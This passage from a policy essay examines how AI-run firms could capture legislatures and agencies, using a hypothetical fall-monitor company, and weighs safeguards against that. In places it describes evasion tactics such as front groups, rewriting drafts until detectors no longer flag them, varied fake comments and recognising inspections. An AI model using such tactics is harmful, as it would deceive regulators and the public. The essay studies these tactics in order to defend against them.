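Regulatory capture could become more common even if some humans keep their power. In the essay's milder outcome, a few owners would keep nearly all the income from AI. They would have far more at stake in each rule than anyone else, and Olson's theory predicts that they would usually win. None of this has happened yet, and the case for it rests on an interpretation of how democracies developed, so it is much more speculative than the claim that AI makes drafting cheaper.

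### The channels compared

The last column grades the evidence about AI-run firms. For ordinary companies the evidence is usually better.

| Channel | With AI-run firms | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: model bills and other drafts | Strengthened | AI can write a version for every state, though a legislator still has to introduce it | Moderate: officials already draft with AI, but nobody has documented an AI-run firm doing so to influence a law |
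| Small clauses in large bills | Strengthened | A cheap search makes small gains worth pursuing | Weak: arguments and simulations, with no known enacted clause |
| Information sent to officials | Strengthened | Volume costs almost nothing, until officials stop reading | Weak to moderate: mass campaigns are real, but AI's part in them is often unclear |
| Careers: jobs and contacts | Dependent on people | The firm has few posts to offer and must hire lobbyists for access | Moderate: good studies of human lobbyists and officials, none of AI-run firms |
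| Outlook: shared views and friendship | Uncertain | The firm has few people to befriend, but officials may absorb views from AI tools | Very weak: hard to measure even for ordinary companies |
| Money: donations and fundraising | Dependent on people | Federal candidates can't take company funds, though companies can pay for independent advertising | Moderate: the legal limits are clear, but scholars dispute what donations buy |
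| Structural power | Uncertain | The firm loses the argument from jobs and may gain one from tax or from dependence on its services | Weak: theory, and a comparison of bank rescues |

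## Safeguards in legislatures

An AI-run firm's main advantage would be producing text at little cost. Legislatures already have defences against text written by outsiders, all designed with human lobbyists in mind. They employ staff to check bills, require lobbyists to register, sometimes disclose who asked for a bill, and limit what members can add to a bill and how late they can add it.

We can test these safeguards on a hypothetical AI-run firm, Larch, which sells monitors that detect when an elderly person falls at home and call for help. Suppose that in every state a family can sue if the company didn't call "promptly". Larch wants the law to count a call within 30 minutes as prompt, so that it can run a cheaper service and lose fewer lawsuits. Its software finds ten legislators in each state who are already working on bills about home care, insurance or consumer protection, and writes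 each a version of the clause that fits her bill. One version says "within half an hour" and another says "within 1,800 seconds". The 500 versions cost Larch $200 each, or $100,000 in total. One legislator in ten agrees to sponsor the clause, so about 50 clauses go forward, one in each state.

The clause is reasonable, since phone networks fail and a company deserves to know what "promptly" means. Nobody can object to it unless they notice it and ask why the limit is 30 minutes.

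### Staff who check the text

The sponsor's clause usually goes to a drafting office, where an attorney makes sure it fits the rest of the law. Larch's software has probably done that already. If the office follows the same neutrality rule as the one in Congress, an attorney who thinks half an hour is too long for someone to lie on a kitchen floor will not say so. Neutral drafters protect the public against badly written law, such as the Missouri bill with the wrong federal citation, but they offer little protection against a well-written clause that serves one company.

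Policy analysts can ask who would benefit from a bill. Legislatures with more staff copy less, although nobody has shown that hiring staff would reduce copying. If a state's legislators introduce 2,000 bills a year and an analyst spends three hours checking each for hidden favours, the work would take 6,000 hours, enough to occupy about four full-time analysts. At $120,000 each, they would cost $480,000 a year, or $24 million across fifty states. That is 240 times what Larch spent, but the analysts would also check clauses written by everyone else.

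Legislators need specialists to assess some clauses. From 1972, Congress had its own in the Office of Technology Assessment, which in its last years had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million a year. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* reports that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called the office "very" useful and nobody called it "not useful". Congress still stopped funding it in 1995, during a round of spending cuts. When someone mailed anthrax to senators in 2001, lawmakers turned to a report the office had written eight years earlier. The survey is good evidence that staff valued the office's advice, but it didn't measure whether the advice made them rely less on lobbyists.

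Attempts to rebuild the office have mostly failed. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) reported that a House committee had approved $6 million to re-establish it, but the final spending act left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had meanwhile taken on some of the office's work and set up a technology assessment office in 2019. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's overall budget by 49 percent, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* proposed making the GAO's technology office permanent.

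A bipartisan group of House members tried again to revive OTA in autumn 2026. Their bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology, which would have to answer any member's request for technical help within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. That is quick enough for a bill that spends months in committee, but not for an amendment that appears the night before a vote. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding. The office could borrow scientists from industry for up to a year. The bill calls for measures against conflicts of interest, but a scientist who expects to return to her company would still have some reason to protect it.

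Without such an office, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. It counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026. Independent advisers would be as useful against an AI-run firm as against any other, because they can judge the text without needing to know who or what wrote it. But there are few of them, and an AI-run firm could send them far more to read.

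### Registration counts people's hours

Lobbying registers are supposed to reveal who is trying to influence the law. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with Congress and senior federal officials. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and drafting count towards the 20 percent if she means to use them in a contact. A company that employs such a person needn't register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. For an outside lobbying firm, the quarterly limit is $3,500 in income from the client.

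Software isn't an individual in the ordinary sense of the word, so its working hours don't count toward a lobbying registration threshold based on people's time, even a strict one like Canada's. Until January 2026 a Canadian company had to register when its employees' lobbying reached 32 hours a month. The limit is now eight hours in any four weeks, and time spent drafting letters counts, according to the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*.

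Suppose ten letters go to one legislature within four weeks. An employee might spend three hours writing each, or 30 hours in all. At Larch, the software writes them and a person spends one minute approving each, or ten minutes in all. The table shows who would have to register under each test.

| Test | Employee writes the letters | Software writes them |
|---|---|---|
| US federal: 20 percent of a person's time over three months | No (about 6 percent) | No |
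| Canada until 2026: 32 hours a month | No | No |
| Canada since 2026: 8 hours in four weeks | Yes | No |
| Any paid lobbying | Yes | Unclear |

Canada's reform closes the gap for human letter-writers but not for Larch. Larch would also stay under a spending threshold, because ten variants cost it only $2,000.

State legislatures, which Larch is approaching, set their own tests for who must register as a lobbyist. An old list from the Minnesota Campaign Finance Board, *Lobbying registration by state*, shows that any pay for lobbying was enough in about twenty states, while others counted hours, days or dollars. States also differ on whether preparation counts as lobbying. Louisiana counts it, but in West Virginia no amount of research counted until someone contacted a legislator, according to the compliance firm MultiState.

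Nay called it an open legal question how disclosure law should change for AI lobbying. A bill in Congress would lower the federal threshold for registering as a lobbyist from 20 percent of a person's time to 10, and would treat paid advisers who direct lobbying contacts as lobbyists, according to Congress.wiki's summary, *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*. The bill would cover more people, but time spent is still the wrong measure for a company whose software does the lobbying. A better rule would require any company to register once it sends a legislator proposed wording, by whatever means.

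Larch would probably have to hire local lobbyists to win sponsors' trust, and registration then works much better. A lobbyist must register in a state where any pay triggers the requirement, and Canada makes hired consultants register any undertaking to lobby, as the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada noted when announcing the lower limit. But a register typically gives the client's name and the general subject, not the clause. Larch could also join a trade association. The federal guidance treats a member that only pays its dues as passive, so the association wouldn't have to list Larch if it did no more than that.

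Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) describes other work that mostly does not appear in federal reports, including strategic advice from former lawmakers, paid influencers and campaigns that get the public to write in.

Enforcement focuses on lobbyists who have already registered. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated from a random sample that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and that about 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. The law doesn't require the GAO to look for people who never registered. In early 2026, the prosecutors responsible for enforcement had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals, with lawyers available as needed, and told the GAO that this was adequate. By then they had received 12,391 referrals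 about missing reports over ten years, and lobbyists had filed the reports in about 46 percent of those cases.

Software could help find unregistered lobbyists. In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained models on the text of federal bills to predict which had attracted lobbying. The models were right 88 percent of the time on heavily lobbied bills. They also flagged many other bills on which nobody had reported lobbying, though some of those may only have resembled lobbied bills. Accuracy was lower when the data included lightly lobbied bills, so a single clause that took little lobbying would be hard to detect in a long bill.

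### Naming the author

A legislature can also require the record to show where a bill came from. An official at the National Conference of State Legislatures told the Center for Public Integrity that more than half of the states keep their drafting files confidential. Wisconsin makes its files public, and they can include the emails and notes that went into a bill. The state's Legislative Reference Bureau drafts all legislation for introduction, and its *Legal services* says that the bureau keeps a file for every bill introduced since 1927.

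These files have exposed things that politicians wanted hidden. One from 2014 showed that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. In 2015 Governor Scott Walker said that changes to the state university's mission statement had got into his budget by mistake, but the file showed that his aides had asked for them. That July, a motion in the legislature would have made all drafting files confidential, according to the Center for Media and Democracy's *Mergers of Legislative Council and Legislative Reference Bureau Discussed Behind Closed Doors*, but the files are still public.

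A lobbyist can stay out of the drafting file by phoning the sponsor, who then submits the wording as her own. Larch's name would appear only if a sponsor forwarded its email. Wisconsin Legislature's *Drafting files* warns that the contents vary widely and that the bureau doesn't keep them to document anyone's intent. Files on proposals that nobody introduced stay confidential, so if Larch sent ten versions to get one accepted, the public wouldn't know.

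New Hampshire legislators considered a narrower rule in 2017 that would have required sponsors to disclose when a bill was a "model act". According to Granite State Progress' *ALEC Exposed NH Disclosure of Model Acts Flyer 2017* (2017), a text counted as a model act only if a group or business had officially voted to adopt it and then distributed it in more than one state. That definition fits ALEC exactly, but Larch holds no vote and never sends two states the same text, so sponsors of its bills would have nothing to disclose.

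In Wisconsin, Representative Chris Taylor proposed making groups like ALEC register as lobbyists. Rick Esenberg, president of the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, objected that people should be free to tell the legislature what to do without first meeting regulatory requirements. Dawn Penich-Thacker, an Arizona campaigner, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that outsiders could write any bill they liked, but the bill would have to cite its sources. Esenberg's objection has much less force against this rule, because the duty would fall on the bill's sponsor, who holds public office.

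European institutions have adopted versions of this, usually called a legislative footprint. Since 2023, the member who steers a bill through the European Parliament has had to attach a list of the organisations and people who gave input on it. Since 2024, German ministries have had to explain how far lobbyists contributed to the substance of a draft law. Both rules put the duty on the official, so they apply whether the outside author was a person or a program. But the disclosures don't show who proposed which words, and the official decides what counts as a contribution.

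A rule that sponsors must name the source of any outside wording would put Larch's name on all 50 clauses when they were introduced, and would take each sponsor a few minutes to follow. Larch could evade the rule by setting up a local "family carers' alliance" in each state to send the text. Sponsors would then name the wrong source in good faith, unless the law also required the alliance to disclose who funded it.

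### Whether a label changes votes

Disclosing who wrote a bill may inform nobody. Voters don't read bills, and a legislator who already likes a clause won't mind where it came from. Many sponsors of model bills knew they were introducing somebody else's text. If nearly every bill named a company or a charity as its source, readers would soon stop checking the names.

The swaps bill is the best evidence that publicity about industry's role in a bill can change votes. A few Democrats, including Representative Kildee, stopped supporting it after the New York Times reported Citigroup's part in it. Support fell from 90 percent in committee to 71 percent on the floor, but most of that drop probably reflects the difference between a finance committee and the whole House. Progressive members were also campaigning against the bill, so we can't credit the switches to the news alone.

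The bill still passed by 170 votes, and its text later became law. Disclosure seems to have changed a few minds, which would matter only in a close vote. The disclosure also came after the committee stage, when members could most easily have rewritten the text.

A label can be useful even if hardly anyone reads it. Marcus Stanley of Americans for Financial Reform told NHPR that technical help from the American Cancer Society on a cancer bill is different from a bank writing a bill that benefits itself. Without a label, an opponent can't tell the two apart. And if all 50 sponsors named Larch, a reporter could find every clause by searching for that name, however much the wording varied.

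### One subject, and time to read it

Most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, mainly to stop legislators from bundling unpopular measures with popular ones. Congress has no such rule, so it could pass the Citigroup provision as part of a spending bill.

Courts enforce the rule, sometimes by striking down an entire law. Missouri's Supreme Court did this in 2023 to a law that had begun as a bill on how counties publish their financial statements and ended up also banning people from sleeping on state land without permission. The ruling came about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Somebody had to sue first, and the court also struck down parts of the law that nobody objected to. Judges also have to decide how broad a subject can be, and "health" or "commerce" can cover almost anything.

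This rule wouldn't stop Larch, because its software had looked in every state for a bill about home care or a closely related subject. Small clauses often fit the subject of their bill, as the oil drillers' deduction did in the 2025 tax law. The Senate's Byrd rule sets a comparable limit on budget bills like that one by letting senators strike out provisions that have no real effect on the budget, but a tax break has an obvious effect.

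A minimum reading period is more promising. California's voters decided in 2016 that a bill must be online in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote, except in an emergency. New York requires three days, but the governor can waive the wait by certifying that a vote is urgent. The US House has a 72-hour rule that a majority can set aside. In December 2014, congressional leaders published the spending bill with the swaps provision on a Tuesday evening, and the House passed it that Thursday.

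A three-day wait before a vote used to be too short for reading a long bill. At ten pages an hour, one person needs 100 hours to read 1,000 pages. An AI system can go through them in minutes, which leaves people most of the three days to check what it found and call legislators. AI therefore makes the waiting period a stronger safeguard. An AI-run firm gains nothing similar from the delay, since it doesn't need time to find its own clause.

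Deadlines for amendments work in much the same way, because they make sponsors reveal a clause while opponents can still respond. They also make it hard for legislators to correct a real mistake on the last day, so most legislatures let a majority waive the deadline. As a result, leaders who want to add a late clause usually can.

### Searching by meaning

A search for shared runs of words, like the one reporters made in 2019, would miss Larch's 500 variants. A newer method compares meanings. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applied this method to 91 model policies. The researchers cut each policy into overlapping chunks of 200 words, because one embedding for a whole document would average a relevant passage with everything around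 it. They compared every chunk with 31 definitions of policy features and kept the best match for each policy.

A legislature could use the same method to compare new bills with one another, although it wasn't originally used to look for hidden authors. The method should identify "half an hour" and "1,800 seconds" as similar. Larch's clause is only about 25 words long, so the bills would have to be split into chunks much shorter than 200 words, which would produce more accidental matches.

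Suppose legislators in all the states introduce 100,000 bills in a session. If the system finds 40 of Larch's 50 clauses but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other bills, staff would have about 1,040 alerts to check. At half an hour each and $60 an hour, checking them would cost about $31,000, far less than putting four analysts in every state. If the system wrongly flagged 10 percent, checking would cost about $300,000. One state has little reason to pay for a search that mostly helps the other 49, so a body that serves all the states would have to run it.

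Matching can't protect the first state where a clause appears, because there is no earlier copy to compare it with. It also doesn't identify who wrote the clause. Rui Kaneya, who worked on the 2019 investigation, told the National Press Foundation that the best stories uncover the interests behind a copied bill, and finding the copy is usually only the start of that work. Larch could also run its drafts through any publicly available detector and rewrite them until the detector no longer flagged them.

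AI could instead review each bill by itself. Sanders and Schneier expect it to spot faults such as a repeated list that leaves out an item in one place, though they note that tools that find loopholes can also create them. Early results in Congress are poor. The Congressional Research Service tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Some of those models must now be out of date, and a summary fit for Congress to publish has to be right throughout. A reviewer that only flags odd clauses for a person to check can be wrong much more often and still save time. But an office that relied on unchecked summaries might easily miss a detail such as the definition of "promptly".

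The table puts the safeguards in the order in which Larch's clauses would meet them, using the assumptions above.

| Safeguard | Stage | Result for the 50 clauses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying register | First contact | Names Larch if it hires lobbyists, probably not if software does the work | One filing per state |
| Drafting office | Before introduction | Tidies the clauses and passes them on | None extra |
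| Sponsor names the source | Introduction | Names Larch on all 50, unless it uses front groups | Minutes per bill |
| Matching by meaning | After a second state publishes | Finds about 40 | About $31,000 for all states |
| Policy analysts | Committee | Find many, if they read every bill | $480,000 a year per state |
| 72 hours to read | Before the final vote | Gives opponents time to find them | Three days' delay |
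| Single-subject rule | Court, after enactment | None, because the clauses fit their bills | A lawsuit, and perhaps the whole law |

Naming sources and matching by meaning give the most benefit for the resources they take, and each catches cases the other misses. If Larch hides its name behind a front group, a search can still find the clause by its meaning. An honest label identifies Larch as the source in the first state, where there is no earlier bill to match. Once somebody has found the clause, legislators still have to decide whether half an hour is too long, and Larch's sponsor may persuade them that it isn't.

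## Safeguards in agencies and courts

Congress could also leave Larch's question to an agency. Suppose a federal law required fall monitors to call for help "promptly" and told a health agency to define the word. Larch would then have to persuade the agency's officials. Unlike legislators, they must go through notice and comment and may have to defend their definition in court.

### Reasons and records

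Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges take this to mean that an agency must examine the relevant evidence, answer the significant comments and explain its choice. In the best-known case, from 1983, carmakers had opposed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the federal road safety agency had cancelled it. Insurance companies, which pay for drivers' injuries, sued. The Supreme Court rejected the cancellation, partly because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

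The insurers only had to show that the agency's reasons were poor, not that carmakers had influenced anyone. This is far easier than meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The agency must also give reasons for a rule that suits an AI-run firm. But somebody has to pay for the lawsuit, and judges normally see only the evidence that the agency had. If Larch knew that slower calls led to more deaths and never told the agency, a 30-minute rule might look reasonable in court.

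Records of private contacts can show who talked to officials. The Administrative Procedure Act restricts such contacts only in trial-like proceedings, so agencies mostly set their own policies for ordinary rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, requires outsiders who discuss a pending rule with its decision-makers to file a summary that names the people present. OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders. The public learns less from these records if the people present are hired lobbyists who know only one clause of a firm's plan. A policy of filing every message would work equally well whether people or software sent them. But many agencies keep no such records before they propose a rule, when outside groups can already influence it.

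### How procedure helps legislators

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) why politicians make agencies announce their plans and take comments. Legislators can't watch thousands of decisions, and undoing a bad one may take a new law, which those who gained from the decision will oppose. The announcement keeps an agency from surprising Congress with a finished rule. Legislators can then learn from the comments which constituents object, and use the delay to put pressure on the agency.

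Congress can also make the process favour the groups that backed the law, for instance by assigning the burden of proof. A drug maker must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, which favours patients over manufacturers.

This argument is about control by legislators, which may not protect the public. If an industry wrote the statute, the same procedures help hold the agency to the industry's terms. Critics usually object that only groups with money can use these procedures, and business did dominate the comments that the Yackees studied. The procedures may also fail to favour the groups that legislators intended. Steven Balla (1998) studied a reform of Medicare's fees that Congress had meant to favour primary-care doctors, and found that the agency did not give their comments extra weight.

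McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also assume that a thousand angry letters come from a thousand upset people. That assumption fails with an AI-run firm, which can produce the letters even when nobody is upset.

### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case brought by fishing companies that objected to paying for monitors on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it for a long time.

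The decision left some agency discretion in place. If Congress tells an agency to define "promptly", a court asks only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. So Larch's rule would get much the same review as before. If the statute used the word "promptly" without telling an agency to define it, a judge would have to decide whether half an hour is prompt.

An agency can no longer count on a court to accept its reading of the law, whether the agency is strict or is lenient because industry has won it over. Companies therefore have more reason to spend money on persuading judges. Federal judges serve for life, hear from both sides and limit the length of briefs, so the volume of text matters less in court than in a rulemaking. But they have no engineers or doctors on staff, and may struggle to notice what a good technical brief leaves out.

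A few days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. It held that the six-year time limit on most such lawsuits starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. An AI-run firm that could set up new companies cheaply might therefore use one to challenge almost any old rule that affects its business, although the new company would have to show a real injury.

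### Eighteen million fake comments

The largest known abuse of notice and comment predates today's AI. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

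Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents per comment. It also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The group's members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast (Common Dreams, 2021). According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. It hired marketing companies to sign people up with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them invented the responses. One used personal details stolen in a data breach.

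Even more fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million of them, and investigators never found the source of another 1.6 million. The totals for both sides were therefore misleading measures of public opinion.

Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay penalties and give up profits totalling more than $4.4 million, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The broadband companies paid nothing because the Attorney General found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", though she said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

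That kind of punishment depends on finding a person who knew. An AI-run firm that wrote its own letters would have no contractor to blame, and its stored instructions might show its intent more clearly than an executive's memory would. But a fine deters only a firm that expects to be around to pay it, and an AI-run firm with few assets might not be around.

### Weighing arguments and counting comments

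Federal agencies are supposed to weigh arguments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A million copies of one argument therefore count, in law, as one argument. Research that Tran and colleagues cite also suggests that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

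The number of comments can still matter politically, and it was very easy to fake. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to its public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal research grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.

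Officials who count responses to public consultations need to remove the fraudulent ones first. In 2023 the British government asked the public about restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses, of which it identified 90,835 as fraudulent. Nearly all of the fraudulent responses opposed the restrictions, while 79.6 percent of the valid ones supported them, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19 percent.

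The officials noticed that the fake responses came in rapid succession from a small group of internet addresses and used the same wording, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. A careful AI-run firm could vary the wording and send the responses from more addresses.

Weighing arguments has a weakness too, because a firm can send many different ones. Suppose Larch's software files 2,000 comments, each making a separate technical point about phone networks, batteries or ambulance times. An official who spends two hours on each needs 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The agency can use software to group similar points, but if it overlooks one that a judge later considers significant, the judge may strike down the whole rule. It would be safer to make each commenter put its main points in ten pages and let the agency ignore the rest. Larch could still file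 through front groups, so the agency would also have to ask who paid for each comment.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Reporters have documented several suspicious campaigns since 2025, but mostly haven't shown that AI wrote the comments. The head of CiviClick, which sent the letters against Southern California's furnace fees, denies that AI wrote them. In the Bay Area, a business group ran a similar campaign through another platform, Speak4. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written the letters sent in their names, but the business group also denies using AI. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times traces the Bay Area campaign to a project of the Bay Area Council, whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, but says it's unclear whether fossil fuel companies paid for it.

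In spring 2026 the US Labor Department received more than 12,000 comments supporting a plan to let retirement savers invest in private equity and cryptocurrency. Some carried the names of dead people. The comments followed five templates and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers for a week, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*. Comments that differ only in the name look more like the work of a simple script than of a language model, which could easily have written 12,000 different ones. The best evidence of AI writing is still the complaint from the film researcher who says that software reversed her letter about the Paramount merger.

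California's legislature responded in August 2026 by passing SB 1159. The bill bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and lets agencies treat messages from AI differently from messages from people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, said AI shouldn't get the three minutes that a person gets to speak at a school board meeting.

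The ban on impersonation by AI may miss campaigns like those in California, where organisers deny using AI. A ban on sending comments in other people's names without permission, by any method, would cover them. Neither ban would stop Larch from commenting under its own name, and there would be little reason to stop it, since an agency can judge its argument on the merits.

### Paying for an opponent

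These procedures work best when somebody with money opposes the industry, as the insurers did in the airbag case. Governments can also create such an opponent. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes doing this through "tripartism", which would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a place in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. The group could then see whether an official was quietly favouring the firm.

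A firm could also try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that a group that goes easy on industry can lose its place.

State utility consumer advocates are the closest existing example. In most American states, a commission decides how much profit an electricity company may earn on its shareholders' investment, and a public office argues the customers' side. If shareholders have invested $4 billion in a utility with 2 million customers, each tenth of a percentage point of allowed return costs customers $4 million a year, or $2 each. As in Olson's theory, no customer would hire an expert to fight over $2, but an office with a $4 million annual budget would pay for itself if it lowered the return by a tenth of a point.

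Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared decisions across states in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014) and found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. The states decided whether to create one, so states with advocates may already have been tougher on utilities. Lower returns aren't always good for customers, since a utility that earns too little may put off repairs.

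An advocate's office doesn't depend on the firm having employees, a conscience or a reputation, so it should be effective against an AI-run firm. The office would need enough money and software to keep up with what the firm files. California helps with this by making utilities reimburse groups that contribute substantially to a decision, so a firm that drags out a case may have to pay more of its opponents' costs.

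### Careers, budgets and tests

Cooling-off rules delay the move from government to industry. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on, and bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. A general rule usually doesn't count as a specific case, so an official who helped write Larch's rule could often lobby on it after the year ended.

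Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that utility commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to take private jobs after leaving office, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

Cooling-off rules are designed for firms that want to hire a former official. An AI-run firm may want only her knowledge. It could pay her for a week of advice on which arguments persuade her former colleagues, and its software could use that advice for years. Federal law mostly allows such advice as long as she doesn't contact the agency herself. To close this gap, the rules would have to cover paid advice as well as lobbying.

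Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people who work on AI policy. An agency that negotiates its fees with companies, as the Food and Drug Administration does, has a reason to keep them content, and one that depends on Congress for money is exposed to companies that lobby Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve to avoid both problems, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in the same tax law that gave oil drillers their deduction. An agency with independent funding can therefore still lose money if an industry gets a cut included in a large bill.

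An agency with its own laboratory can also check what a firm tells it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers measured higher emissions on the road in 2014, and the company admitted cheating in 2015 after federal and Californian regulators pressed it with further tests. The official tests had been designed on the assumption that a car couldn't detect them. An AI-run firm may be even better than Volkswagen at recognising an inspection, so Larch's regulator should buy monitors in shops and have volunteers fall over at home, without warning the firm.

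### Auditors and the firms that pay them

Governments that can't do their own testing often make firms hire an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories had to have their pollution measured by auditors they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that the auditors kept reporting readings just below the legal limit, although independent checks often found much more pollution.

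In an experiment with 473 factories, researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, checked some of their readings and later paid them extra for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the experiment combined these changes, it doesn't show which mattered most. It does suggest that legislators should take care over who chooses and pays the auditor under laws like Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits of large AI developers.

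In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private companies a much larger role in regulation. (Clark works for Anthropic.) The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license several private regulators to achieve them by their own methods. Every firm would have to hire one of these regulators. The government might need to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 firms, and a regulator that failed to deliver the results could lose its licence.

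Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might try to keep its clients by helping them cheat. They cite the agencies that rated risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which happened after inspectors had repeatedly warned that federal oversight was inadequate.

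Letting firms switch regulators adds to the danger. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American lenders it oversaw, and lenders could move to it from other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did so in 2007, a few months before it ran into serious trouble. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition would be hard to sustain in a market with only two or three AI developers.

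*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, firms can see how careful a regulator is, and they behave safely only if the regulator is careful enough to deter them. The table gives a simplified example in which careful testing costs a regulator $1 million, the government's payment is $3 million, and a careless regulator catches nobody.

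| When the government pays | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $2m | $3m |
| Only if the regulator catches an unsafe firm | −$1m | $0 |
| Unless the regulator misses an unsafe firm | $2m | $0 |

Rewarding regulators for each violation they catch fails because a careful regulator deters its firms from breaking the rules and then has nothing to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. This requires the government to discover the misses. If it discovers them with probability q, a careless regulator expects to earn $3 million × (1 − q). That is less than the careful regulator's $2 million only if q is above one third. Governments would therefore still need their own testers.

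An AI-run firm fits this model well, since it would probably be quicker than people to learn how closely a regulator was monitoring it. If it could choose its regulator, it could also send each one a trial application and hire the most lenient. Random assignment, which Duflo and colleagues used, would prevent this but would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting AI developers choose to submit to a government-approved private body in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813. The protection is worth most to a company with a lot to lose. An AI-run firm with few assets, whose owners could close it after an accident, would have little to fear from a lawsuit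 and so little reason to join. A government could address this by requiring the firm to carry insurance before it opens, which would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect it.
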